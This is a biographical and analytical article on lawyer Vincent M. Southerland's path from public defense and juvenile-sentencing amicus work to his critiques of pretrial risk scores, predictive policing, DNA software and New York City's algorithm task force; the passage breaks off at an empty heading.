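# Vincent M. Southerland: his career in public defense, civil rights litigation and law teaching, and how it led to criminal justice technology

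## What did Southerland do as a lawyer before he came to NYU?

Vincent M. Southerland is an American lawyer and an associate professor at New York University School of Law, where he is faculty director of the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law. He first encountered the scoring tools he now criticizes while working as a public defender, representing people charged with crimes who could not afford a lawyer. At the time, he treated the tools as one more thing to argue about in court.

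In *Change Agent*, a 2021 NYU Law profile, Southerland traces his interest in race and policing to 1991, when he was 13 and watched news footage of police officers beating Rodney King. He gave his eighth-grade oration on the subject soon after. He studied political science and sociology at the University of Connecticut and graduated in 1999, according to *Vincent M. Southerland*, his entry in Justia's online directory of lawyers. He then earned a law degree from Temple University, where he graduated cum laude and was an articles editor of the law review, according to NYU Law's 2020 announcement of his faculty appointment. After law school, he clerked for Judge Theodore McKee of the federal Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit and then for Judge Louis Pollak of the federal district court in eastern Pennsylvania.

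From there he went to Georgetown University on an E. Barrett Prettyman Fellowship, a teaching fellowship in criminal defense. He taught in the law school's Criminal Justice Clinic and earned a master's degree in trial advocacy, which Justia dates to 2006. In June of that year he joined the Bronx Defenders, a public defender office in New York City, and stayed until August 2008. He then spent seven years at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights law organization. In 2015 he joined the Federal Defenders of New York in the Southern District, which includes Manhattan. He moved to NYU in February 2017.

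Neither Justia nor NYU Law's official biography gives a year for the Temple degree or the clerkships, though both must fall between 1999 and 2006. Southerland's 2008 start at LDF is inferred from his seven years there and his move in 2015. He told Vitkin, in *Criminal Justice Reform Series [Part III]*, an interview for the *Brown Political Review*, that he had been a public defender "in the Bronx and in DC," but the official biography lists no defender office in Washington. He probably meant his time at the Georgetown clinic.

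### The bail decision and the release score

A person arrested in New York City first sees a judge at arraignment. The judge hears the charge and, if the case continues, can release the defendant on a promise to return (release on recognizance), set bail, which the defendant stands to lose by not coming back, or order detention without bail. The prosecutor may ask for a particular amount. Whether a client with no money goes home or to jail depends on the public defender's argument for release or for a sum the family can raise. The defender has often only just met the client, and cites facts such as an address, a job, a relative in the courtroom or a record of returning to court.

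At arraignment, a judge may also consider a score from a risk assessment instrument, a tool that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. Judges use such tools in decisions on release, sentence or supervision. In NYU Law's *Broken Tools*, a profile from 2022, Southerland recalled citing the assessments when they favored his client and suggesting problems with the calculation when they did not. With so much else going on in the courtroom, he said, he did not think deeply about the broader role the instruments played. This is hardly surprising, since a defense lawyer's duty is to his client, and a favorable score is worth citing whatever he thinks of the formula. Southerland published his critique of such scores in 2021, more than a decade after he left the Bronx.

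He did not name the tool he had in mind, but New York City's criminal courts used a release score in those years. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a nonprofit under contract with the city, introduced the score in 2003 and kept it until a later update. CJA staff interview people after arrest and send the court a recommendation on release. *An Evaluation of CJA's New Release-Recommendation System* (Siddiqi, 2007), a primary source, gives the score's formula, which had six questions that CJA answered from the interview and the criminal record.

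| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the defendant report an address in the New York City area? | +3 | −2 |
| Does the defendant have a working home telephone or a cellphone? | +1 | −2 |
| Is the defendant in work, school or training full time? | +1 | −1 or −2 |
| Does the defendant expect someone at arraignment? | +1 | −1 |
| Is the defendant free of earlier bench warrants? | +5 | −5 |
| Is the defendant free of other open cases? | +1 | −1 |

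A bench warrant is a judge's order to arrest someone, typically for missing court. Conflicting answers to the third question also lowered the total. Siddiqi gave the range of totals as −12 to +12, although the listed penalties can add up to −13. A total of +7 or more meant low risk and a recommendation for release on recognizance. Totals from +3 to +6 meant moderate risk, and totals of +2 or lower meant high risk and no recommendation. A charge of bail jumping, an attached bench warrant or conflicting information about where the person lived ruled out a recommendation regardless of the total.

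A man with a Bronx address and a cellphone, but no job, nobody waiting for him in the courtroom, no earlier warrants and no open cases, scored 3 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 5 + 1 = 8, and CJA recommended release. If the same man had one old bench warrant, his score dropped ten points to −2, well into the high-risk band. Everyone with an earlier warrant was in that band, because even five favorable answers and one warrant added up to only +2. Someone with no warrants and no open cases, but also without an address, a phone, a job or a companion in court, scored 0 and was also in the high-risk band.

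A defender could raise a client's score. Correcting a wrong "no" about a telephone added three points, and finding a relative who would come to court added two, enough to move a borderline client into a better band. A defender could do much less about an old warrant.

The score predicted missed court dates, as CJA designed it to. Siddiqi followed defendants arrested between November 2003 and January 2004 who were released before their cases ended, and counted anyone who drew a bench warrant as a failure to appear. The rate was 7% in the low-risk group, 14% in the moderate group and 21% in the high-risk group, which works out to about 14% overall. "High risk" was therefore a relative term, since nearly four in five released defendants with that label never missed a court date.

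CJA argued for the tool by comparing it with its predecessor, which had looked only at a defendant's ties to the community. In *CJAs New Release-Recommendation System*, Siddiqi (2004) argued that the new score would put many more people in the low-risk group without increasing missed appearances, and so reduce the number held in jail before trial. The first part of this prediction came true, as the share of defendants whom CJA recommended for release rose from 27% to 42% across the city and from 22% to 40% in the Bronx, while the failure-to-appear rate among recommended defendants fell from 10% to 7%.

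Judges released 54% of defendants on recognizance under the old system and 56% under the new one, a difference that Siddiqi thought could be random. But their decisions matched the recommendation more closely. They released 77% of defendants recommended for release, up from 61%, and 37% of those without a recommendation, down from 45%. Siddiqi declined to say whether judges were relying on the score or the score had come closer to what they would have done anyway. If judges were relying on it, Southerland's habit of citing good scores and contesting bad ones made sense.

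CJA has since replaced the formula. The current version uses eight factors that the agency drew from an analysis of 1.6 million cases, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026). The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) describes it as validated. CJA's *Release Assessment* stresses that anyone can inspect, challenge and correct the assessment in an individual case. That is an advantage over a judge's hunch, which nobody can inspect, but it is limited to the case at hand. A lawyer can show that the client owns a phone, but an arraignment is a poor place to ask whether owning a phone should count.

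### Paying bail, and doing without it

The Bronx Freedom Fund, which operated at the Bronx Defenders, posted bail for clients who could not afford it. When a defendant returned to court and the case ended, the fund got the bail money back and could use it for someone else. Southerland told Vitkin that he had referred a few clients to the fund and that it had bailed some of them out.

Robin Steinberg founded the Bronx Defenders and was its executive director while Southerland worked there. She later built a larger organization on the same model, the Bail Project, and asked him to join its board, where he has served since it began in 2017. By the time of the interview, the Bail Project had helped more than 16,000 people, and Southerland was looking forward to its campaign in the South, with sites in cities such as Baton Rouge, New Orleans and Charlotte. He said the organization's ultimate goal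 was to put itself out of business.

Southerland's defense work left him with a harsh view of the courts. He said that winning rarely meant an acquittal and more often meant protecting the client from as much harm as possible. He described walking up to the courthouse every day past lines of Black and Brown people who were there for their own case, for a relative's case or as witnesses. He concluded that "the system is not broken—it is working exactly as designed," and said it was designed to preserve a racial caste system.

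A lawyer who stands in arraignments day after day can see who bears the burden of the criminal justice system, but that experience alone doesn't show why anyone built it that way. The claim about design needs historical evidence, and in the interview Southerland asserted the history without arguing for it. Someone who thinks the racial pattern comes from poverty, neglect or bad laws passed for other reasons could accept everything he saw and still reject the word "designed."

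Southerland argued that bail exists to bring people back to court, so courts should release as many people as possible before trial and help them return with rides, text reminders and phone calls. CJA already notified released defendants of their court dates. He rejected risk scores as a substitute for bail, arguing that racism taints the data behind the predictions and that the predictions will reflect it.

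People who defend cash bail reply that a defendant with money at stake has a reason to come back, and that detention keeps dangerous people off the street. Southerland answered the first point by saying that the Bail Project's clients return although the money is not theirs. He gave no return rate, and the clients of a bail fund are not a random sample of defendants. There is some independent support for his view in CJA's data, since about 86% of the released defendants Siddiqi studied missed no court date. But that group includes people who had paid bail and leaves out everyone who stayed in jail, so the figure doesn't show how defendants would behave if judges released nearly all of them. On the second point, he simply denied that holding people before trial makes anyone safer. The New York score could not have been used to check that claim, because it estimated only missed appearances.

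Advocates of risk scores take a position between the two. They agree that most defendants will return to court, and they want to give judges a documented reason to release those people without asking for money. Siddiqi also thought courts could use the scores to release moderate-risk defendants under supervision, an option New York City did not then have. Southerland wants many of the same people released, but he objects to choosing them by a number drawn from past records. He also objects to the supervision, since he regards years of probation or parole as needless intrusion.

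### LDF and the Federal Defenders

At LDF, where he became a senior counsel, Southerland moved from individual defense to cases about race and punishment. According to NYU Law's biography, he successfully represented people under death sentences across the South and children serving life without parole, led LDF's advocacy on race and policing, and was lead counsel in school desegregation and employment discrimination matters. The biography names no cases, and the few that can be traced to him are all about life sentences for children. In each of them, he did not represent the defendant but worked on a friend-of-the-court brief, which an outside group files to give its view on the legal question.

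The first was *Graham v. Florida*, which the Supreme Court heard with *Sullivan v. Florida*. Terrance Graham and Joe Sullivan were serving life without parole for non-homicide crimes they had committed before turning 18. *Brief for the NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc* (Payton, Adegbile and colleagues, 2009) supported them on behalf of LDF and two other organizations. Southerland, who had left the Bronx about a year before, was counsel of record, the lawyer formally responsible for the filing.

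The brief seems to draw on experience interviewing teenage clients. A defense lawyer depends on the client's trust and help, but teenagers tend to mistrust adults, have a poor understanding of what courts and lawyers do, and judge the future badly. Differences of race and class make these problems worse. So the lawyer learns less about what happened, and the client may take or refuse a plea bargain for poor reasons. The resulting sentence is less likely to match the young person's guilt. The brief concluded that because life without parole is so severe and final, this risk of error makes it cruel and unusual punishment for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime.

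The Court ruled on May 17, 2010 that the Constitution forbids life without parole for a juvenile who did not commit a homicide. NACDL (2010), the association of criminal defense lawyers that had joined the brief, pointed out that the Court had noted the special difficulties juveniles and their lawyers face. The ruling was a victory for Graham and Sullivan, but it was narrower than the brief had asked for, since children convicted of homicide could still receive the sentence.

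The Supreme Court took up that remaining group in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), which involved two people who had been 14 at the time of the crime. Southerland is the first lawyer listed on LDF's brief, *Brief of NAACP et al. in Support of Petitioners* (Southerland, Payton and colleagues, 2012), and the argument had shifted from the lawyer's difficulties to race. The brief contended that racial stereotypes had driven the laws that exposed children to life without parole, and that courts imposed the sentence on children of color at markedly disproportionate rates. It concluded that race was distorting the judgment of blame on which a sentence is supposed to depend. It again asked the Court to exempt all young people.

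The Court again went part of the way, striking down mandatory life without parole for crimes committed under 18 but letting judges impose the sentence at their discretion. In *Life Sentences Should Not Apply to Children*, published in The Root about a year after the ruling, Southerland complained that Iowa's governor had replaced mandatory life terms with 60 years before any chance of parole. He also objected that Nebraska had set a 40-year minimum, with parole possible after 20, while keeping life without parole available. He traced the original laws to the "superpredator," a supposed new type of violent young offender, usually imagined as Black or Latino. The idea frightened legislators in the early 1990s, and later crime figures discredited it. Southerland (2015) developed that history in a law review article, *Youth Matters*, arguing that the stereotype had led to children of all races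 no longer being treated as children.

The third brief, *Amicus Curiae Brief of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Inc* (Jafary-Hariri, Ifill and colleagues, 2014), supported Raymond Carp, Dakotah Eliason and Cortez Davis in Michigan. Southerland was one of several lawyers on it. In the brief, LDF blamed the superpredator myth for the state's harsh juvenile sentencing laws. LDF made the same point to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that March in *Juveniles Sentenced to Life Without Parole in the United States of America* (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2014), reporting that youth of color were 29% of Michigan's children and 73% of the children serving life without parole there. The Michigan Supreme Court was still deciding then whether *Miller* applied to people sentenced before that ruling.

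Those prisoners got relief through a different case, *Montgomery v. Louisiana*, in which the Supreme Court made *Miller* retroactive in 2016, after Southerland had left LDF. Michigan then had to resentence more than 370 people, and about half of them had been released by December 2023, as Michigan Public (2023) reported.

His policing work at LDF is harder to separate from the organization's. In January 2015, LDF urged a presidential task force to press police departments for public data on stops and use of force, training on racial bias, civilian oversight and systems to spot officers with patterns of misconduct. *Statement by the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Inc* (Ifill, 2015) was submitted under the name of LDF's president, Sherrilyn Ifill, and how much of it was Southerland's work is unknown.

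Later in 2015 he went back to representing individual defendants, in federal court with the Federal Defenders, on whose board he now sits. He has said little in public about particular cases there. In NYU Law's 2021 profile, he described a pattern across all three jobs. Most of his clients' stories began with poverty, mental illness, addiction, poor health or a lack of schooling or work, and they ended up in prison after "all the other institutions that have failed them throughout their lives." After about two years as a federal defender, he left to become the Center's first executive director.

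## How did the Center bring him to algorithms and the courts?

NYU Law founded the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law in February 2017 to confront laws and practices that oppress people of color, and hired Southerland as its executive director. Anthony Thompson, a professor at the law school, was its faculty director. NYU Law reported that the launch filled an auditorium and two overflow rooms, with former attorney general Loretta Lynch among the speakers. In the first year, the staff consisted of Thompson, Southerland, an administrator and one research fellow, with students helping. Deborah Archer, a civil rights lawyer who had also worked at LDF, joined Thompson as co-faculty director in 2019.

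The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law focused on race in the criminal legal system, particularly in the discretionary decisions that police officers, prosecutors, judges and parole boards make in individual cases. Officials were starting to base some of these decisions on software, and the Center feared that the software would repeat the system's existing biases, as it explained in its *2017–2018 Year in Review* (2018). Bail reform made the problem urgent because many states that wanted to move away from cash bail turned to risk assessment instruments to decide whom to release.

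In November 2017 the Center and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) held a closed meeting on these tools with civil rights lawyers, community organizers, data scientists, court administrators and tool designers. The participants agreed that the tools needed outside oversight and should be used to reduce the number of people in jail. They did not agree on which risks a tool should measure, or what it should do about racial disparities in the records.

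The Center then helped write a joint statement of civil rights concerns. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights released it in July 2018, and nearly 200 organizations had signed it by that fall. The Center drafted the principle on race. According to that principle, the instruments are not race-neutral, which weighs heavily against using them, but a jurisdiction committed to one should use it to eliminate unwarranted racial disparities.

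Southerland joined a council advising the New York City Criminal Justice Agency on the redesign of its release score. He also advised Philadelphia while it considered whether to build a pretrial tool. But when Pennsylvania's sentencing commission proposed scoring people at sentencing, the Center and the AI Now Institute, an NYU institute that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, filed objections. They objected again in August 2019, according to the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *2018–2019 Year in Review* (2019). Advising on a redesign can make a tool less harmful, but it also gives the tool some of the adviser's credibility.

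### The 2018 essay and the algorithmic impact assessment

In April 2018 Southerland made his case to general readers in an essay for an ACLU series on artificial intelligence and civil liberties. The essay covered both the scores that judges consult and the forecasts that police use to choose where to patrol. Southerland (2018) argued that the problems start with the data. In Ferguson, Missouri, Black people were 67% of the population and 93% of those arrested. In Newark they were 54% of the population and 79% of arrests. In New York City, 83% of police stops were of Black and Latino residents, and 88% of stops led to no further action.

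Software that learns from such records treats the pattern of policing as the pattern of crime. It sends officers back to the same neighborhoods, where more police make more arrests, and those arrests become new data. Southerland took this account of a feedback loop from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

The argument is strongest for offenses that come to light only when an officer sees them, such as jaywalking, for which Black people faced 95% of the charges in Ferguson. It is weaker for burglaries and shootings, which victims and witnesses report. Comparing charges with population shares also cannot separate biased policing from real differences in offending. The argument's strength also depends on what a tool predicts. New York's release score predicted missed court dates, which have less to do with where police patrol, but its question about open cases still counted earlier arrests.

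Southerland did not ask for an end to the tools in this essay. He wanted their users to correct for racism in the data, to listen to people with experience of the system, and to use the tools only where the aim was due process and fewer people behind bars. He also called for algorithmic impact assessments, which AI Now had proposed for New York City's agencies. He described four parts:

- The agency publishes a list showing how and when it uses algorithms to make decisions about people.
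- Independent auditors get meaningful access to the tools.
- The agency builds up enough expertise to understand what it is using.
- Members of the public get a chance to evaluate the agency's use of a tool and dispute it.

Under an assessment of this kind, a city that wanted to score defendants for release would first have to disclose the score. Outside researchers could then compare its predictions with what defendants did, and check whether it wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk more often than white ones, a pattern ProPublica's reporters had found in a risk tool two years earlier. City staff would need to understand the result, and residents could use it to oppose the score. This goes well beyond correcting one client's answers at arraignment, but it provides only information and a chance to object. Southerland did not say what result should force a city to drop a tool.

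### The Litigating Algorithms workshop

In June 2018 the Center, AI Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, brought together lawyers who had fought government algorithms in court and experts who had helped them. AI Now's account of the day, *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), called it the first workshop in the country to compare such cases across areas of law. The organizers asked each presenter questions such as how the case had emerged, how the lawyers got information about the algorithm, and what they would do differently.

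The civil cases relied mostly on due process, the constitutional rule that government must give people notice and a fair chance to object before it takes away something they are entitled to. In Idaho, the ACLU challenged a secret formula that set Medicaid benefits for people with disabilities. In Houston, a teachers' union sued over software that rated teachers by their students' test scores. The vendor's insistence on secrecy helped the union, because teachers could not contest a rating that nobody would explain to them. In Arkansas, lawyers had to examine a home care program's code and documentation to learn that it failed to account properly for cerebral palsy and diabetes.

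A panel of technical experts added that lawyers should examine the assumptions behind a system as well as its code. In Arkansas, the framework left out medical conditions, and the programmers then made mistakes in turning it into software.

Criminal defense lawyers relied more on the rules of evidence. Southerland moderated both criminal law sessions, and public defenders presented in each. Blase Kearney of the Public Defender Service for the District of Columbia spoke about a juvenile case. Jessica Goldthwaite of New York's Legal Aid Society and Chris Flood of the Federal Defenders, Southerland's former office, spoke about DNA software with Nathan Adams, a systems engineer.

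### A violence score in juvenile court

In the Washington case, a young person pleaded guilty to robbery in a plea bargain, partly because he expected probation, and then behaved perfectly while he waited for sentencing. Before the hearing, an evaluator assessed him with SAVRY, a structured tool for estimating a young person's risk of violence. The result was "high risk," and probation was no longer an option.

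His lawyers obtained the tool's questions and the instructions for administering it. One risk factor was "parental criminality" and another was "community disorganization," which meant living in a neighborhood considered violent. A third was the young person's history of offending, measured by his contacts with police. All three depend partly on where police focus, so a child from a heavily policed neighborhood could score worse than a child elsewhere who had behaved the same way.

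Next they looked for evidence that the tool worked. The juvenile court had used it since 2004, and everyone had assumed that researchers had validated it rigorously. The lawyers found two studies. One was 20 years old, and the other was an unpublished master's thesis that no one had reviewed. The defense's count is too low for SAVRY in general, which psychologists have tested in several published studies. It may cover only studies that support the way this court used the tool.

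The lawyers then brought a Daubert challenge, a request that a court exclude expert evidence because its scientific method has not been shown to be reliable. Under the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use and whether the relevant field accepts it. The judge in Washington ruled that the assessment had not been sufficiently validated and excluded it.

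It had taken 14 years for anyone to bring such a challenge. Defense lawyers at the workshop said that most of their colleagues lacked the time, energy or expertise, and that even well-funded offices struggled to get the information they needed. Southerland's habits at arraignment fit this explanation.

The victory was also smaller than it first appeared. Southerland gave an update at a second workshop in June 2019, and *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) describes what happened. The judge had limited his ruling to the one case because he knew of no other successful challenge to SAVRY. After he rotated off the juvenile court, his successors rejected the ruling as a precedent and ordered the assessment over defense objections, promising to give it "appropriate weight." They reasoned that they could see the same underlying information as the evaluator.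 But a judge who knows a child's history still can't tell from it whether SAVRY combines those facts into a reliable prediction, which was the point of the original challenge.

### The dispute over DNA software

The other criminal law session dealt with probabilistic genotyping, software that calculates how strongly a mixed or partial DNA sample points to a particular person. A sample from a doorknob or a gun may contain traces from several people, with some genetic markers missing, so an analyst often cannot simply say whether it matches a suspect.

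The software estimates how probable the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it and how probable it would be if only unknown people had. It divides the first figure by the second to get a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the sample is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed, not that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he did. If 10,000 people were equally plausible sources before the test, the odds against any one of them were 9,999 to 1. A ratio of 1,000 reduces the odds against the suspect to about 10 to 1, so other evidence would be needed to show that he probably contributed.

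The presenters first objected that the calculations are now too complex for most laboratory staff to reproduce without the program. An analyst on the witness stand can therefore report the number but cannot check it by hand. The presenters also pointed out that laboratories are tested and certified for their biology and chemistry, while nobody may have properly tested the software for bugs.

Prosecutors and developers generally answer that a laboratory can test the program on mixtures from known people. Such tests are good evidence of how the program handles similar samples, but weaker evidence of how it handles unusual mixtures or whether it has a bug that appears only under rare conditions. A defense expert may need the code to examine those problems.

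The presenters therefore wanted judges to consult computer scientists and software engineers, as well as the forensic biologists prosecutors can point to, when deciding whether the relevant scientific community accepts a method. Acceptance is only one factor under *Daubert*, but New York's state courts follow an older test, from *Frye v. United States*, that depends on it, so the choice of experts can matter even more there.

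### What the 2019 workshop added

By the second workshop, Southerland was also an area lead at AI Now. He moderated a session on defendants who may not know that police used an algorithm, which they would need to know before they could challenge the science. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must hand over evidence that could help the defense on guilt or punishment. The session addressed whether this duty covers the software's output.

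One case concerned Willie Allen Lynch, whom a Florida court sentenced to eight years for selling $50 worth of crack cocaine. Undercover officers knew the seller only by a nickname and had taken a cellphone picture of him. An analyst ran the picture through a face recognition program, which returned Lynch and four other suspects. The program gave Lynch one star, on a rating scale of unknown reliability, and gave the others none. Lynch's whole defense was that police had the wrong man, but he did not receive the other photographs before trial. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he could not show that the people in them looked like him, which was hard to do without the photographs.

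Kentrell Hickerson, who received a 100-year sentence in New Orleans, learned only from news reports that the city had been using Palantir software to map people's social connections. His alleged gang membership was central to the case, so a map of his connections might have helped him. Prosecutors said the software had played no part in the case, which Hickerson disputed, and the judge denied him a new trial.

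Richardson and two colleagues recommended that prosecutors open their files in any case involving an algorithm, and that defense lawyers get training in how the systems work. They had also become more cautious about lawsuits, writing that litigation "at best, has been effective in pausing demonstrably bad ideas." After Arkansas lost in court, for example, the state brought in a new assessment tool, under which about 30% of the people on the program lost their eligibility, although the criteria had not changed. They proposed judging a lawsuit by whether it changed the agency, and not just the algorithm.

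### New York City's task force

While the workshops looked at algorithms one case at a time, New York City was trying to set rules for all its agencies. In August 2017, City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. City officials objected on grounds of security and feasibility, and warned that people might game the systems, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019). The Council replaced the disclosure requirement with a task force and passed the bill 47–0.

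Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed Southerland in May 2018 as one of 12 members from outside government, according to the New York City Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio Announces First-in-Nation Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Systems* (2018). They sat with officials from agencies that used such systems, including the police department. The law gave the group 18 months to recommend:

- which automated decision systems the city should regulate
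- how a person could get an explanation of a decision
- how to test a system for disproportionate effects on protected groups
- what to do for people whom a biased system had harmed
- what information to give the public
- whether the city could archive old systems and their data

The law defined an automated decision system as a computerized algorithm used to make decisions or help make them. Read literally, this definition could include a spreadsheet, and members spent months arguing over it. Some preferred to keep it broad so that it would cover every important system. Others thought rules for so many tools would be impossible to carry out.

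The more serious dispute was about access to information. In April 2019 two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the researcher Solon Barocas, complained to the Council that the city had not identified "even a single system" for them (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). They said that the city had cited privacy and security, and that only the day before the hearing had it said it might provide two examples. The city had also made the group abandon a standard form for collecting facts about each system. They asked the Council to give members a legal right to the information if the city kept refusing. At the same hearing, the chair of the task force, Jeff Thamkittikasem, made clear that the city did not plan to produce a list of systems. He and his co-chairs first wanted to develop criteria for recognizing an automated decision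 system.

The city eventually showed the group four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report that November. Its recommendations, which were advisory, included a central office to guide agencies, a ranking of systems by priority, public education and a process for checking high-priority systems for unequal effects. Some members had wanted the office to have enforcement powers, but the group could not agree.

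These proposals covered similar ground to the impact assessment that Southerland had endorsed in 2018, but with weaker obligations. Agencies would publish information about their most important systems, but only after a legal and security review. They could invite outside experts to help assess a system, but did not have to. In December, *Nonprofit Quarterly* (2019) called the result "toothless" and complained that most of it was background; the recommendations do take up only nine of the 33 pages.

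On December 4, critics outside the task force published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report edited by Rashida Richardson of AI Now. They wrote it before they had seen the city's report, so they criticized the process and not the final recommendations. They objected to the lack of a list and to poor public notice of meetings. According to Richardson, the city cut the time for public comments at the first public forum by 30 minutes without explanation.

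The city defended the process as a first attempt with no model to follow. The task force said it had to protect personal data, public safety and vendors' proprietary information. It also said its recommendations had to be general for members to reach consensus, and that general recommendations would last longer as technology changed. These are reasonable grounds for withholding some details, but they do not explain why members waited almost a year without learning the name of one system, since a name and a purpose would rarely reveal anything sensitive.

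Southerland's own opinion of the dispute does not appear in any of these documents. He did not sign the testimony, and he neither contributed to the shadow report nor endorsed it, although another task force member, Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, did endorse it. The task force presented its recommendations as a consensus without attributing views to individuals. In June 2019, he and co-chair Brittny Saunders met Brooklyn tenants about their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance to their building, although private housing was outside the task force's mandate.

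De Blasio released the report with an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, as the New York City Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order to Establish Algorithms Management and Policy* (2019) announced. The officer was to write guidelines for agencies and develop a process for reporting on their algorithms. A committee of officials and another of appointed members of the public would advise the officer. Stoyanovich called the order a necessary step.

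In January 2022 Mayor Eric Adams merged the post into a new Office of Technology and Innovation. A week after the task force reported, Council Member Peter Koo had introduced a bill that became Local Law 35 of 2022. It requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use, a version of the list that the city had declined to give the task force. These arrangements may have changed again by 2026.

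### The defense lawyers' inquiry into policing

During the same years, the Center contributed to a national inquiry by NACDL, which set up a task force in 2017 to study data-driven policing. NACDL uses this term for tools that analyze data to determine "where, how, and who to police." These include predictive policing software, which uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. NACDL chose the broader term partly because companies such as Palantir did not describe their products as predictive.

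The task force spent two years interviewing police, technology experts, academics, lawyers and community representatives. The Center testified, and an appendix to the resulting report, NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, lists Southerland. NACDL released the report in September 2021 and recommended that police not use these systems at all, according to its announcement of a panel on the subject, *Disrupting Minority Report* (2021). That went further than Southerland's 2018 essay, which had set conditions for using such tools. By the time the report came out, he had joined the full-time faculty, and the appendix gives his title as assistant professor of clinical law.

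## What has he argued, taught and worked on as a law professor?

Southerland joined NYU Law's full-time faculty in July 2021 as an assistant professor of clinical law. He took charge of the Criminal Defense and Reentry Clinic, which he had taught in 2019–20. In a law school clinic, students work on real cases under a lawyer's supervision. This one takes up to eight students for a full year, according to NYU Law's course description, *Criminal Defense and Reentry Clinic*. They spend 12 to 15 hours a week in two public defender offices and meet for a seminar on representing clients and on the wider problems defenders can take on.

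He also teaches practicing lawyers. In 2022 he trained members of the New York Criminal Bar Association on challenging face recognition and members of the Denver Bar Association on race in pretrial practice, according to the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022). That March he spoke at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that was drafting a framework for managing the risks of AI.

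Southerland and Deborah Archer were co-faculty directors of the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law until she left the role in 2023, as he wrote in the Center's *2022-2023 Annual Report* (2023). He has been sole faculty director since. NYU Law described him as an assistant professor in March 2022, and he later became an associate professor. According to NYU Law, he now holds that rank and both directorships, and Patrice Sulton is executive director, a job he once held.

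### What the scores count

Southerland (2021) published his first long article on technology, *The Intersection of Race and Algorithmic Tools in the Criminal Legal System*, in the Maryland Law Review the year he joined the faculty. He asked whether predictive tools had reduced racial inequality in policing, bail and sentencing, as their supporters had hoped. He thought they had not, in large part because of what the tools count.

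He had already argued in 2018 that police data record what police do. He now added that arrest statistics leave out what happens after an arrest. An arrest still counts if prosecutors drop the charges, so a neighborhood where officers make many weak arrests looks more dangerous than it is.

He also objected that most pretrial tools combine the risk of rearrest and the risk of missing court in one score. A man who loses track of dates could get the same score as a man who is likely to commit a robbery, although the first might need only a text message reminder. New York's release score did not combine the two risks.

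Sentencing tools typically use criminal history, antisocial attitudes, demographics and socioeconomic status. Southerland called this digital profiling because it bases a person's treatment on his resemblance to a group. But any prediction about a person, including a judge's, relies on what other people have done. The objection is stronger against factors a defendant cannot be blamed for, such as age or poverty.

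### The Oakland and Virginia studies

For policing, Southerland relied on a study of Oakland, California, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a predictive policing program, to Oakland police records of drug crimes to simulate which places it would target for patrols. They compared these places with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on census data and a national health survey.

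The survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mostly to low-income neighborhoods of color and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This is good evidence that the algorithm reproduces a skew in its data. It doesn't show what happened in any city that bought the program, because no patrol acted on these predictions.

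The Virginia study examined a risk score that the state had introduced for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to divert the lower-risk ones from prison and jail. Two economists, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, used sentencing records from before and after the change to estimate its effects. According to NYU Law's summary of how Southerland uses the study, the score did not reduce incarceration, repeat offending or racial disparities, and it disadvantaged young defendants.

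Being young raises a defendant's risk score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Even with an accurate score, a judge must still choose between punishing a young person for something that would once have helped him and giving up much of the score's predictive value.

Los Angeles, one of PredPol's best-known customers, dropped the program in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over parts of the business. Predictive policing has continued, and *The Data Justice Act* (Resheff, Witt and colleagues, 2026), a report that Southerland co-wrote, treats it and pretrial scores as current problems.

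### How a false gap lasts

Biased records can sustain themselves. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but a city sends 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second. If each patrol records five offenses, the city's data will show 300 offenses in the first district and 200 in the second, and assigning patrols in proportion to those counts would repeat the same split.

If the city now assigns patrols in proportion to the records, the first district gets 60% of them, because it has 300 of the 500 recorded offenses, and the same thing happens the next year. The false gap never closes, and the data seem to confirm the city's choice. If the city instead sends every patrol to the top-ranked district, the next year's records show 500 offenses there and none in the other, bringing the running totals to 800 and 200. Resheff and colleagues cite a study in which a tiny initial difference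 similarly led an algorithm to put nearly all patrols in one of two areas with equal crime.

The example assumes that the city learns of crime only through its patrols. Suppose residents of each district also report 400 burglaries a year, wherever the patrols are. The first year's records then total 700 for the first district and 600 for the second, and proportional assignment gives the first district about 54% of the patrols. A year later its share is below 52%, and the gap between the districts keeps shrinking. The danger depends on how a department assigns its patrols and how much of its data comes from the public. A city could check both before buying anything.

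### Turning the tools around

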